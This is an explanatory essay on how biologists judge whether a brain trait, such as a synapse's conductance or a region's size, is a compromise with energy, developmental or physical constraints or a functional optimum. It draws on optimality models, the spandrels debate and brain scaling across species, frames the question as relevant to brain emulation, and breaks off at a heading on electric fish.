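# Methods for telling whether a brain trait is a compromise with a constraint or the best design for its function

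## What does it mean to call a brain trait a compromise?

A neural parameter is a measurable quantity in a nervous system, such as how often a neuron fires, how many ion channels sit in its membrane or how large a brain region grows. Some parameters may have the best possible value for the work the trait does. Others may be compromises, with only the best value possible given the animal's diet, the size of its skull or the way its embryo develops. Physiologists, comparative biologists and theorists have several methods for telling these cases apart, and biologists and philosophers have argued for decades over how far to trust those methods.

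The difference matters in practice for brain emulation. An emulation is a software model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that brain works. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would contain the trace of that memory, or lack it for the same reason the brain did.

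A brain emulation would not need food or a skull, but its initial parameter values would come from a brain that needed both and ran on about 20 watts. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a review of neuroscience and computing, attributes low firing rates, among other features, to pressure to save energy. If that is right, an emulated brain would fire sparingly because of a shortage that no longer exists, which raises the question of which inherited values would still serve a purpose. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg ask a similar question about human enhancement in general, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an improvement, why has evolution not already made it?

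### Optimal under a constraint

Claims that a trait is optimal have a common form. Młynarski (2025), in *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations*, sets it out for neurons of the retina, but it applies to any neural parameter θ:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \,[\,B(\theta) - \lambda\, C(\theta)\,]$$

B is the benefit, such as the information a neuron transmits, and C is the cost, such as the energy it uses. The cost weight λ converts units of cost into units of benefit, and θ* is the trait value that maximizes B − λC. A researcher calculates θ* and compares it with the value in the animal.

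The benefit is an average over the stimuli a neuron receives and the noise that corrupts them, so the best design depends on both. Młynarski describes a recording from thousands of the retina's output neurons. Each responds to a small patch of the image and compares the centre of the patch with its surround. Neurons covering the dim lower part of the visual field, where noise is relatively strong, had broad, shallow surrounds, while those covering the upper part had sharp ones. Theory had predicted that cells doing the same job would differ in this way.

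At θ*, a small increase in the parameter adds as much benefit as cost, so B′(θ*) = λC′(θ*). Setting λ to zero removes the cost. If the cost was flat around θ*, the benefit was already at its peak, so the best value stays the same. If the cost was still rising at θ*, the benefit was rising too, so the best value increases.

A constraint is anything that keeps a trait from the value that would serve its function best, such as limited energy, limited space or the way the brain develops. A trait's value is a compromise if it is best only while a named constraint holds, and a functional optimum if it would still be best for the function without that constraint. Either label means little unless the constraint is named, because the same trait can be a functional optimum with respect to energy and a compromise with respect to space.

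A trait can be both optimal and constrained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* explains that people who build optimality models take a set of constraints as given and ask what is best within it. Amundson's *Two Concepts of Constraint* (1994) gives an example from foraging research, in which a bird keeps choosing a poor source of food when a rich one is available. The choice looks like a mistake until someone finds that the bird cannot see the difference, and then it may be the best choice open to that bird. This reasoning is sound, but a modeller could keep adding constraints until almost any behaviour appeared optimal.

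A constraint can also loosen by degrees. Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton (2026), in *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, modelled a synapse that trades reliability against energy. Synapses release their transmitter in packets. Raising either the number of packets ready for release, n, or the probability, p, that each one is released when a spike arrives makes the response vary less from trial to trial but uses more energy. For a fixed average response, the best n in the model is proportional to λ^(−1/6) and the best odds of release, p/(1−p), to λ^(−2/3), where λ is the weight given to energy use. If λ falls to a tenth of its value, the best n rises by about half, a release probability of 0.2 rises to about 0.54, and the variance of the response drops to about 15 per cent of what it was.

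In the same model, the value "without the constraint" is hard to define. As λ approaches zero, n grows without limit and p approaches one, so there is no finite functional optimum. In a real synapse, something else, perhaps room for the packets, would limit n first.

### Five verdicts

A parameter can also have its value because it is a by-product of another trait, because the value hardly matters, or because development produced no better variant for selection to favor. Together with compromise and best design, these make five possible explanations, which differ in what they predict about the best value once a constraint is removed. Removing a constraint from an emulation would not itself change any parameter, because the software does not evolve.

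Night vision is a good candidate for a functional optimum. In the dark, single photons contribute measurably to what a person sees. The rods, the receptors for dim light, also produce spurious signals, and this dark noise limits how reliably the retina can count photons. Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, notes that the circuits behind the rods have filters matched to the rods' signals and noise, and that the system could hardly do better. With respect to energy, such a filter looks like a functional optimum, because an unlimited energy supply would not change the noise of a given rod, and so would not change the best filter for it. It is harder to say whether the rods themselves justify the energy they use. They are among the most metabolically active cells in the body, and Bialek acknowledges that nobody knows how to weigh that energy use against the benefit.

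Direct experimental evidence for a compromise comes from Harris, Jolivet and colleagues (2015). *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* describes their experiments in slices of rat brain, at the synapse where a fibre from the eye meets a relay cell in the thalamus, on the way to the visual cortex. Only about one incoming spike in five triggered an outgoing one. Using an electrode under computer control, the team imitated the synapse's conductance, which sets how much current flows into the cell, at strengths from a tenth to twelve times the natural one. A larger conductance transmitted up to four times as much information, but it also let in more ions, which the cell must use energy to pump out. At twelve times the natural strength, where information was highest, bits per molecule of ATP (the cell's fuel) had fallen by more than half. The natural conductance was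 the most efficient in six of the ten cells, and in three more the most efficient setting was between half and three times the natural one.

Efficiency here is the ratio of benefit, B, to energy use, C. The conductance that maximises this ratio also maximises the general formula, B − λC, when λ equals the maximum ratio. If energy use carried no penalty, the best conductance would be larger.

Two later works support this reading. Harris, Engl and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses*, found the same pattern at the next synapse along the pathway. Stone (2026), in *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance*, derived a curve relating efficiency to conductance that accounts for about 77 per cent of the variation in the 2015 measurements. Stone's derivation assumes that efficiency peaks at the natural conductance, so it is evidence only about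 how efficiency falls away from that peak.

The relay synapse has another feature that may be a by-product, meaning a trait that exists because it comes with another trait and was not itself selected for. Two spikes that arrive close together are more likely to get through than two that arrive far apart, presumably because a single small current often fails to bring the cell to its firing threshold and two can add up. Harris and colleagues mention this as a possible extra benefit of the small conductance. If it is only a by-product, the preference for pairs should disappear when the conductance is large enough for every spike to get through. Losing it could still do harm. Gould and Lewontin (1979) called by-products "spandrels", and Fitch (2012) explains in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* that evolution can later put a spandrel to use, so cells further along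 the pathway could by now depend on receiving pairs.

The exact values of some traits probably matter very little. The light receptors of a fly's eye form a regular lattice, while the cones of a human retina are scattered irregularly. Bialek and collaborators calculated how much information about natural scenes 1,141 receptors would capture in each arrangement. The lattice always captured the most, but over a wide range of conditions a completely random scatter was only a few percent worse. Selection may therefore barely act on the position of a particular cone, in which case the position could change with little loss of performance whether or not any constraint is removed. However, the calculation measures only information, and a few percent less of it could still matter to an animal's survival. Also, when performance depends on many parameters, some combinations of small changes from the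 optimum barely affect it while others reduce it sharply, so a parameter that can safely change along with others may not be safe to change alone.

The last possibility is a limit on available variation. The blind spot of the vertebrate eye is a candidate. The vertebrate retina grows out of the embryonic brain with its nerve fibres on the side facing the lens, so they have to leave through a gap that contains no receptors. The fibres of an octopus retina leave from the back, so an octopus has no blind spot. If vertebrate development has never produced an eye wired from behind, selection could not have favoured one. Brigandt argues in *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability* that selection is irrelevant to a variant that development cannot generate, however useful it would be. Removing a limit of this kind would make new values of the trait possible, but they would not necessarily be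 better.

### Constraints on form and constraints on adaptation

John Maynard Smith and colleagues gave the usual definition of a developmental constraint in 1985. They defined it as "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes", or a limit on how much phenotypes can vary, that results from the make-up or dynamics of the developmental system. (A phenotype is an organism's observable traits.) How well the organism functions is not part of this definition. Amundson argues that many biologists include it anyway, and so confuse constraints on form, which restrict the forms development can produce, with constraints on adaptation, which keep the organism less well adapted than it could have been.

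A thought experiment by the biologist Pere Alberch, which Amundson discusses, shows what a constraint on form is. A chart plots every observed animal by two measurements, and the points gather in clusters with empty space between them. Selection may have eliminated the forms that would fill the gaps, or perhaps no embryo can develop into them. To find out which, a researcher would take the animals of one cluster, relax selection as far as possible, raise the mutation rate and let them breed for many generations. The gaps would fill if selection had kept them empty, but most would remain if development had. The researcher could interpret this result without knowing which forms are better adapted.

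A constraint on form becomes a constraint on adaptation only if selection would have favoured one of the missing forms. Amundson's example is the spiral arrangement of leaves on a stem, where plants show only a few of the conceivable patterns. Karl Niklas found in computer simulations that some patterns catch less sunlight than others, but that a plant could make up the loss by changing the distance between its leaves or their tilt. So although development restricts the pattern, the plant as a whole need not be worse off.

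Software that emulates a brain could give a neural parameter a value that no embryo could produce, but evidence that development ruled out the value is not evidence that it would be an improvement. If other traits have adjusted to compensate for a restricted one, removing the restriction while keeping the adjustments might gain nothing or do harm. As Amundson admits, it is hard to find out whether a variant would be better. No one can observe how a variant fares if it has never existed, so the judgement depends on hypothetical reasoning, and a well-founded answer is unlikely for most anatomical traits.

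### What software would remove, keep and add

Several constraints on biological brains would have no direct counterpart in an emulation. Emulated neurons would use no glucose, no skull would limit the brain's volume, and signals would not have to travel slowly along axons, the fibres that carry spikes from cell to cell. Parameters that are compromises with these constraints are the obvious candidates for change.

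Limits that come from physics or from the input differ from those set by the body, and an insect's eye depends on both kinds. A lens of width d on a head of radius R covers an angle of about d/R, so smaller lenses give a finer picture. But light of wavelength w spreads as it passes through a lens and blurs the image over an angle of about w/d, which favours larger lenses. The best width, roughly d = √(wR), makes these two angles equal. Bialek recounts that the physiologist Horace Barlow measured insects in a Cambridge museum and found that lens width does grow with the square root of head radius. An emulated insect could have a head of any size, and with four times the radius, the best lens would be twice as wide and the picture twice as sharp. But the wavelength of light would stay the same, at least while the insect looked at the real world through real lenses.

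Noise in the input would also remain, as would the limit on how much information the input carries. In the rat experiment, the spikes from the eye carried 94 bits per second. As the conductance rose, the relay cell's output levelled off slightly below that rate, and no amount of energy could have raised the output above it.

Software would also impose constraints. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the bandwidth between processors, rather than raw processing speed, as the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating a mammal's brain. They estimate that even a simplified model of the mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory, while the largest single graphics processor of 2025 held 288 gigabytes. The cost term in the general formula would change but not disappear. Doubling the volume of a brain region would take up no skull space, but any extra neurons and synapses would take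 up memory. A higher firing rate would use no glucose, but it would load the links between processors in a simulator that sends a message for every spike, so sparse firing could still be useful for a reason unrelated to why it evolved.

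## What did Gould and Lewontin object to in adaptive explanations, and what was the reply?

Claims that a neural parameter has the best available value usually rest on an account of why natural selection would have favoured that value. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, objected that biologists accept such accounts too easily. They criticised what they called the adaptationist programme, in which biologists split an organism into traits, propose a use for each, and treat trade-offs between uses as the only reason a trait might fall short of perfection.

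Neither Gould nor Lewontin doubted that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution. Gould recalled in *The Pattern of Life's History* that he wrote nearly all of the paper, and that he was attacking the idea that selection explains every aspect of an organism's form.

### The mosaics and the arches

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. The mosaic in each spandrel shows an evangelist at the top and, below him, a man pouring water into the narrowing corner. The artists fitted the mosaics to spaces the arches had already left, but the fit is so good that a visitor might think the spaces were made for the mosaics.

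The rat relay synapse described earlier, which favours pairs of spikes, is a neural example. A researcher who found cells further along that respond to pairs might conclude that the synapse evolved to detect pairs. Gould and Lewontin would advise first asking whether any synapse with so small a conductance would favour pairs anyway.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett disputed the San Marco example in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A dome on arches needs something at its corners, but builders could fill them in more than one way. Dennett argued that San Marco's builders chose smooth triangles because they suited mosaics. The correction is fair, and it also applies to the synapse. A weak synapse may have to favour pairs to some degree, but selection could still have adjusted how strongly it does so and over what interval. Anyone who calls a neural trait a by-product should therefore say whether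 they mean its existence or its exact value.

The paper's other image is Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best. In *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, a parody of the paper's style, Queller (1995) complained that such imagery can mislead as well as inform. Queller also thought the comparison was backwards. Pangloss explains his venereal disease by saying that Europe could not have had chocolate without it, since Columbus's voyage brought both. He is treating the disease as a useless consequence of something else, which is the kind of explanation Gould and Lewontin recommend.

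Queller also described the paper as part of a political attack on sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that history, because Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright had already taken opposite sides on the power of selection by 1931. In any case, Gould and Lewontin's motives and style don't affect whether their objections are sound.

### Separate traits and convenient compromises

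Before explaining a trait, a researcher has to decide what counts as one. Gould and Lewontin's example is the human chin, which forms where two growth fields of the lower jaw interact. They say that treating the chin as a separate trait leads to an account of its origin opposite to the one most biologists favoured. A neuron's average firing rate may be like the chin, because it results from the cell's inputs, synapses and threshold, and selection could have acted on any of these for reasons unrelated to the rate.

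Gould and Lewontin also objected to how adaptationists use the word "compromise". When a part proves less than optimal, they wrote, adaptationists explain the shortfall as the part's contribution to the best possible design for the whole. They replace one failed claim of optimality with another, without considering that the part might be suboptimal for a reason other than selection. Similarly, someone who finds that a neuron transmits less information than it could might say that the neuron is saving energy, without checking whether that explains the shortfall.

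The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave the best-known reply in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983). He agreed that explaining an organism piece by piece can produce absurd results, but doubted that most evolutionists work that way. He argued that every adaptation is a compromise between different organs, sexes, stages of life and environments, because selection acts on whole individuals. He still recommended starting with single traits, such as the beaks of Darwin's finches, and moving to larger parts of the organism only when that fails. He also criticised biologists who were so put off by bad adaptive stories that they said "best possible compromise" and stopped explaining.

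Mayr's point that every adaptation is a compromise is too general to support a verdict on a particular parameter. Calling a firing rate a compromise doesn't show what the best rate would be if energy were unlimited. To reach a verdict, biologists need to identify a specific constraint and show that it shifts the best value. There is some evidence of this for the relay synapse, where energy efficiency could have peaked at a different conductance but peaked at or fairly near the natural one in most of the cells tested. Gould and Lewontin's objection is a good one against compromises that biologists offer as excuses, but it is much weaker against a compromise that has passed this kind of test.

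### When an adaptive story fails

In 1976 David Barash reported an experiment on mountain bluebirds. While the males of two pairs were away, he placed a stuffed male near their nests, once before the females laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked both the stuffed male and their own mates. They then attacked the stuffed male less and almost stopped attacking their mates. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity while it can still reduce the number of offspring they father.

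Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had come to recognise the dummy. Showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs had appeared would have separated the two explanations. Morton and colleagues then repeated the study on eastern bluebirds, and no male attacked his mate at any stage. They proposed, without questioning Barash's account, that spare females are scarce in this species, so a male who drove his mate away would have trouble replacing her. They described both results as consistent with evolutionary theory.

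A neuroscientist could reason the same way. Suppose someone explains a low firing rate as a way to save energy, learns that these cells use little energy on spikes, and then proposes that the low rate keeps memories from interfering with one another. Either explanation might be right, but it would be a mistake never to ask whether the rate results from something else, such as the way the cell's threshold develops.

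Mayr answered that trying a second hypothesis when the first fails is normal in every science. Students of bird navigation, for example, considered the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn as possible cues. But Amundson points out that Gould and Lewontin never called adaptive hypotheses unfalsifiable. They accepted that individual adaptive explanations fail, but objected that biologists never seem to give up the belief that the trait is an adaptation of some kind.

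Mayr argued that chance should be the explanation of last resort. He reasoned that a biologist can make selection probable by showing that it would favour a feature, but can probably never prove that a feature arose by chance.

This argument is flawed because chance is not the only alternative to adaptation. By-products and developmental limits have causes that biologists can look for directly. Gould and Lewontin describe work by the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher on a slanting pattern of ridges and colours that recurs throughout the molluscs. In many clams the colours can have no visual use, because the animal lives buried or has an opaque outer layer. The pattern also varies much more where it seems useless than in the few species where it has a plausible function, such as camouflage. Seilacher could therefore argue that the pattern is a by-product of shell growth without first ruling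 out every adaptive explanation. A comparable test for a neural trait would be to look for the same feature in cells where it could not serve the proposed function.

So the demand to test non-adaptive explanations alongside adaptive ones still stands. Queller conceded that sociobiologists in the 1970s produced hypotheses faster than they tested them, though he thought much of the work had since held up. He also reported a finding that a large fraction of the papers citing Gould and Lewontin mention the non-adaptive alternatives, explain why they do not work in the case at hand, and settle on an adaptation. That could reflect careful testing, or a habit of mentioning the alternatives only to dismiss them.

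### Present use and origin

According to a museum label in Boston, *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to help it rise from the ground. Gould and Lewontin accepted that the legs had some use, but objected that this does not explain why they became small. The animal's ancestors had longer front legs, and the reduction probably accompanied the growth of the head and hind legs.

The reply is that many questions about function do not depend on history. Mayr's example is William Harvey. Asking why veins have valves led Harvey towards the circulation of the blood, and he did not need to know how the valves evolved.

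Evidence about present function can support calling a trait a "functional optimum" or a "compromise", because these labels also describe how well its value works now. Calling a trait a by-product is a claim about its origin and needs historical or developmental evidence. The error Gould and Lewontin identified would be to conclude, without such evidence, that an efficient firing rate evolved because it is efficient. It is equally wrong to conclude that a trait is useless because it originated as a by-product.

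### Drift, growth and several good solutions

Gould and Lewontin also listed ways in which a trait can arise without selection for the best design. One is genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is. Its strength relative to selection depends on the product Ns, where N is the population size and s is the variant's advantage or disadvantage as a fraction. Harmful variants often take over a population when Ns is about one or less, but rarely when it is large. Even a helpful new mutation has a chance of only about 2s of spreading to the whole population.

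If many genes affect a trait, selection on each one is weak. The density of an ion channel could be such a trait. Each gene might change the density so little that drift determines which variant spreads, and the density could end up some way from its best value.

Pleiotropy, the influence of one gene on several traits, is another obstacle because selection on one trait can hold another in place. The standard reply is that new mutations remove genetic obstacles over evolutionary time. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Parker and Maynard Smith's *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (1990) for this reply. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, likewise explain that optimality modellers focus on traits and leave out the genes because they expect selection to overcome such obstacles in any important trait.

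The strength of this reply depends on how often a suitable mutation arises and how much advantage it gives. Suppose one arises once in 50 generations and gives an advantage of 0.1 per cent. It will succeed about once in 500 appearances, so the average wait is 25,000 generations. For an animal with a generation time of 25 years, that is more than 600,000 years, and conditions would have to stay much the same throughout. The reply also works only if the mutation can occur. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, repeats Elliott Sober's point that a mutation's usefulness does not make it more likely to arise.

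For by-products, Gould and Lewontin used a neural example. Brain size follows body size roughly as a power law, a relation biologists call allometry:

$$\text{brain mass} = k \times (\text{body mass})^a$$

Across species in the major vertebrate groups, the exponent a is about 0.66, so doubling body size multiplies brain size by about 1.6. Because this relation recurs so widely, Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection produced it, although nobody knew what the advantage was. Among adults of a single warm-blooded species, a is only 0.2 to 0.4, so doubling body size multiplies brain size by 1.15 to 1.3. The geneticist Russell Lande used breeding experiments on mice to show that selection on body size alone changes brain size with an exponent of 0.35, so large mice might have larger brains simply because they are large.

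The mouse result shows that a slope like this can arise without selection on the brain, though it does not rule out such selection in the wild. Mayr noted that selection can also break allometric relations, and expected it to balance the advantage of a new body size against any harm from the altered proportions. If he is right, a by-product should not last if it does too much harm, but could persist indefinitely if it does little.

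A good fit can also come about within a single lifetime. Many sponges and corals suit the currents they live in because the current shapes them as they grow, and genetically identical members of one colony take different forms in different spots. Learning adjusts synapses in a similar way. Selection may explain why an animal can learn, but it did not set the strength of each synapse, so a learned value that is close to optimal is primarily evidence about the learning process.

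Finally, there may be several equally good solutions. The land snail *Cerion* evolves white, thick, squat shells on windy coasts. It has two ways of becoming white, two of becoming thick and three of becoming squat, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. Which combination an island has is a question of history. The same may be true of neurons because of degeneracy, in which different combinations of parameter values produce nearly the same behaviour. One channel density could then be the best only in combination with the other densities in that cell. Mayr accepted this alternative too, and added that an early solution can restrict what evolves later. For example, the arthropods' external skeleton has served them well, but it forces them to moult and limits their size.

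Mayr concluded that all of these alternatives ultimately depend on selection and belong within a properly conducted adaptationist programme. That is hard to accept for drift. Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, finds the reply sensible for someone who regards adaptation as the central question and outrageous for everyone else. Selection plays a part in many of the cases, but it may not explain the feature being studied. For example, selection for larger bodies in mice would explain why their brains grew, but it would not show that the larger brains worked better.

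### Three kinds of adaptationism

The dispute arises partly because people treat different claims as one. Adaptationism is a family of views that give natural selection the central role, and Godfrey-Smith divides them into three kinds.

- **Empirical adaptationism** is a claim about nature. Selection is so powerful, and variation so little constrained, that a biologist can largely predict the outcome of evolution from selection alone.
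- **Explanatory adaptationism** is a claim about importance. The apparent design of organisms is the great question of biology, and selection is the answer to it.
- **Methodological adaptationism** is advice. Looking for good design is the best way to study organisms.

None of these kinds implies another. Richard Dawkins, as Godfrey-Smith reads him, often defends only the explanatory kind. He can accept that most genetic change at the molecular level is random, because the small remainder produced by selection includes everything that looks designed. George Williams may be an example of the opposite combination. He believed firmly in selection but urged biologists to invoke adaptation only when they had to.

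Optimality models require only methodological adaptationism. Suppose a modeller calculates the best release probability for a synapse, and the measured value is half that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an empirical adaptationist would reject the model and build another, perhaps one that includes a drawback that the first left out. A methodological adaptationist could also conclude that selection has had little influence on the trait. Both would do the same calculation, but the methodological adaptationist uses the optimum as a standard for comparison, and a departure from it may be the first sign of a constraint that is otherwise hard to detect. Potochnik (2009) also argues for separating the use of these models from adaptationism in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*.

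The method still makes assumptions about nature. Godfrey-Smith quotes John Maynard Smith, who denied that optimality models require nature to optimise but admitted that they would be useless if organisms were not well adapted at all. A modeller therefore has to believe that selection often produces good results, but not that most traits are optimal. Mayr also defended the method by its record, using the example of Harvey's valves, but past success may not continue. Lewontin suggested that biology had outgrown the approach.

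Novick doubts that the three kinds are separate. Novick argues that the best method depends on the goal, so looking for adaptation first is the best way to study evolution only if adaptation is the main thing worth finding. Without that premise, the advice applies to only one question among many. It is still enough for someone who wants to know whether a neural parameter has the best value for its function.

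### Is a constraint a rival or part of the background?

Gould and Lewontin offered constraints as alternatives to adaptive explanations, whereas people who build optimality models usually treat constraints as background to those explanations. David Stephens and John Krebs, who study foraging, went further and said that without a hypothesis about design, no one would have a basis for proposing a constraint.

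Amundson answers with a second study of spiral leaves. Graeme Mitchison assumed that the growing tip of a plant and its existing leaves give off a substance that stops new leaves from forming nearby, and that a new leaf appears at the first spot where the concentration falls below a threshold. The familiar spirals follow from these assumptions. Mitchison did not have to ask whether the spirals are good for the plant, so one can find a constraint on form without any idea of the optimum.

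Philosophers also disagree about whether a limit can be a cause. Some hold that causes must be active processes, so a limit is only the setting in which selection works. Others count anything whose absence would have changed the outcome as a cause, which would include a limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by Roger Sansom that makes the second view testable by comparing lineages that have the constraint with lineages that lack it.

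Novick removes much of the conflict by splitting the question of why a trait value evolved into two. Selection may fully explain why that value evolved rather than others that were available, but it cannot explain why a value that never appeared did not evolve, because selection acts only on variants that exist. A developmental limit might explain why that variant never appeared.

Energy costs and developmental limits matter in different ways when judging whether a trait is a compromise. Rats with a stronger relay synapse may well have existed and done worse because of the energy it used. If so, the energy cost is part of the explanation by selection, not an alternative to it. A developmental limit instead restricts the values the trait can take, and it makes the trait a compromise only if benefit minus cost would be higher at some value beyond the limit.

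A modeller who keeps a constraint fixed cannot tell whether it changes the best value, however well the model fits the animal. The modeller has to calculate the best value both with and without the constraint, which requires knowing something about values that no animal has. This is easier for small changes than for large ones. John Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith proposed that adaptationism suits a close view of evolution, where populations tend to sit on or near the few fitness peaks within reach. They proposed that it fails on a wide view, where most conceivable forms have never existed and constraints often explain why. A synapse with twice the usual conductance, whose performance experimenters have measured, belongs to the close view, while a vertebrate eye wired from behind belongs to the wide one.

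## What can the scaling of brain regions across species show?

Other species show some of the values a trait could have had. Every mammal has a cerebellum, for example, but its size varies enormously between species, mostly because brain size does. Comparative biologists work out how large a region usually is in a brain of a given size, then look for species that depart from the pattern. Region sizes scale together very tightly across species. Biologists disagree about why, and the answer would help them decide whether a region's size is a compromise with the way brains develop.

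### Fitting a line

The allometric relation between brain and body also describes a region within a brain. If x is the size of the brain and y the size of the region, then

$$y = k\,x^a \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \log y = \log k + a \log x$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope a, and k sets its height. If the slope is 1, the region takes up the same share of the brain at every brain size. If the slope is greater than 1, the share grows as brains get larger.

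In an invented family of fish, k = 0.1 and a = 1.25, with all volumes in cubic millimetres. A fish with a brain volume of 16 has a cerebellum of 3.2, and a fish with a brain volume of 256 has a cerebellum of 102.4. The cerebellum's share of the brain doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, but both fish are on the line, so neither has an unusual cerebellum for its brain size. A third fish, also with a brain volume of 256, has a cerebellum of 153.6, which is 1.5 times the predicted volume. Its residual, the vertical distance from the line, is the base-10 logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.18. If every species in a second family has a cerebellum 1.5 times the volume that the first family's line predicts, the second family's line has the same slope but a higher k of 0.15. Biologists call this a grade shift.

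Grade shifts are easy to interpret only when the lines are parallel. If the slopes differ, the gap between two families changes with brain size, and the lines may cross. Using the whole brain as x is also a problem, because a larger region makes the whole brain larger too. Many researchers therefore compare a region with the rest of the brain, or with a core of other regions.

### Why related species are not separate data points

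Suppose a researcher plots visual area size against brain size for five monkey species and five shrew species, and the monkeys are larger on both measures. The plot has ten points, but if each group inherited its brain from its own common ancestor, the two traits may have changed together only once.

One correction, independent contrasts, uses differences between species as the data points instead of the species themselves. For two sister species, the researcher subtracts the logarithm of one brain size from that of the other, does the same for the region, and scales both differences by the time since the lineages split. Repeating this at every branching point of the family tree gives a set of differences that evolved separately. Phylogenetic generalised least squares, now the most popular method, builds the correction into the regression. It assumes that close relatives have similar residuals,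 so five nearly identical close relatives count for less than five distantly related species.

Correcting for shared ancestry can make a large difference. *Light enough to travel* (2010), a comparison of migratory and sedentary bats, found that migrants have, relative to the rest of their brain, a smaller neocortex (the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain). The p-value was below 0.006 when each species was treated as a separate point, but 0.049 with independent contrasts, which left only about fifteen comparisons.

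Both methods also depend on an assumption about how traits evolve. The usual one is Brownian motion, in which a trait wanders at random and the differences between lineages build up steadily. Lewitus (2018), in *Inferring Evolutionary Process From Neuroanatomical Data*, compares this with a model in which something pulls the trait towards a particular value θ:

$$dY = -\alpha\,(Y-\theta)\,dt + \sigma\,dB$$

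Here Y is the trait, σ dB is a random step and α is the strength of the pull. With α at zero, only the random steps remain. Lewitus refitted a widely used set of mammalian brain volumes and found that the model with a pull fit better for the whole brain, the cerebellum, the medulla and the olfactory bulb. The pull could come from selection or from a developmental or functional constraint, and the equation is the same in each case, so θ is not necessarily the best size for the region. Lewitus also found that phylogenetic regression gave almost identical slopes for data simulated under very different evolutionary processes, so a corrected slope is weak evidence about the process behind it.

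### Growing in concert or in pieces

Finlay and Darlington (1995), in *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, analysed 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores. The size of the whole brain predicted the sizes of its parts very well, with the olfactory system as the main exception. Willemet (2012), in *Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures*, reports that brain size explained more than 96 per cent of the variance in the sizes of the parts. Biologists call this pattern concerted evolution. Stout (2013) found support for it in 19 brain structures from 48 primate species, even after using independent contrasts to control for shared ancestry.

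Finlay and Darlington also proposed a developmental cause. Neurons come from precursor cells that divide repeatedly in the embryo, and different mammals produce the neurons of their brain regions in much the same order. Regions that finish producing neurons late grow disproportionately large in large brains, a rule known as "late equals large".

Another invented example shows how this could produce a power law. Suppose precursors double in each round of division, and that they stop after 10 rounds in one region and after 20 in another. If the whole schedule is a tenth longer in another species, the early region gets one extra round and doubles, while the late region gets two and quadruples. On logarithmic axes, a plot of the late region's size against the early region's has a slope of 2. One change in timing would enlarge every region by a predictable amount, so selection for better vision,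 for example, might enlarge nearly the whole brain.

In 2000 Robert Barton and Paul Harvey argued from comparative data on primates and insectivores that this picture leaves out too much. They found that the neocortex was about five times larger in primates than in insectivores, after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. They also found that strongly connected structures had evolved together, independently of changes elsewhere. This pattern, in which some parts of the brain evolve separately from others, is called mosaic evolution.

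A fit of 96 per cent and a fivefold difference can both be correct because mammalian brains vary in size by a factor of about 100,000. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of a region's size has a standard deviation of 1 across species. If brain size explains 96 per cent of the variance, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.6. In roughly one species in twenty, the region's size would differ from the prediction by a factor of more than 2.5. Finlay and Darlington considered two- to threefold differences consistent with concerted evolution, but a difference that size could matter a great deal to the animal.

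In Willemet's own analysis of 376 mammal species, a single component, essentially brain size, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in 11 brain structures. But no single line describes all mammals. The slope for the neocortex, measured against a core of other regions, ranged from 1.10 in fruit bats to 1.32 in monkeys and apes. A tenfold larger core therefore goes with a neocortex about 13 times larger in fruit bats and about 21 times larger in monkeys and apes.

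The two camps have since moved closer together. In *Developmental structure in brain evolution*, Finlay, Darlington and Nicastro (2001) reported that for 9 of 11 structures, body size and taxonomic group mattered less than the structures' tendency to vary together. In their reply to commentators, they said developmental constraint played an unexpectedly large part but did not claim it was the only influence. According to Willemet, Georg Striedter holds that concerted evolution is the general rule and that exceptions should be more common between large groups, such as classes, than between families.

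Neuron counts are harder to reconcile with "late equals large". If the neocortex grows disproportionately because its precursors divide for longer, it should also gain disproportionately many neurons. *Brain evolution and development* (Montgomery, Mundy and Barton, 2016) points out that the ratio of neurons in the neocortex to those in the cerebellum stays fairly constant across mammals, although the ratio of their volumes varies widely. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (Magielse, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) puts the ratio at about four new neurons in the cerebellum for each new one in the cerebral cortex. Much of the extra volume of a large neocortex must therefore come from neurons that are larger or further apart. Even so, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution as a consequence of concerted and mosaic changes* (2014), which counted neurons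 in 41 species, concluded that particular groups had undergone mosaic changes, although scaling was otherwise concerted.

### Electric fish

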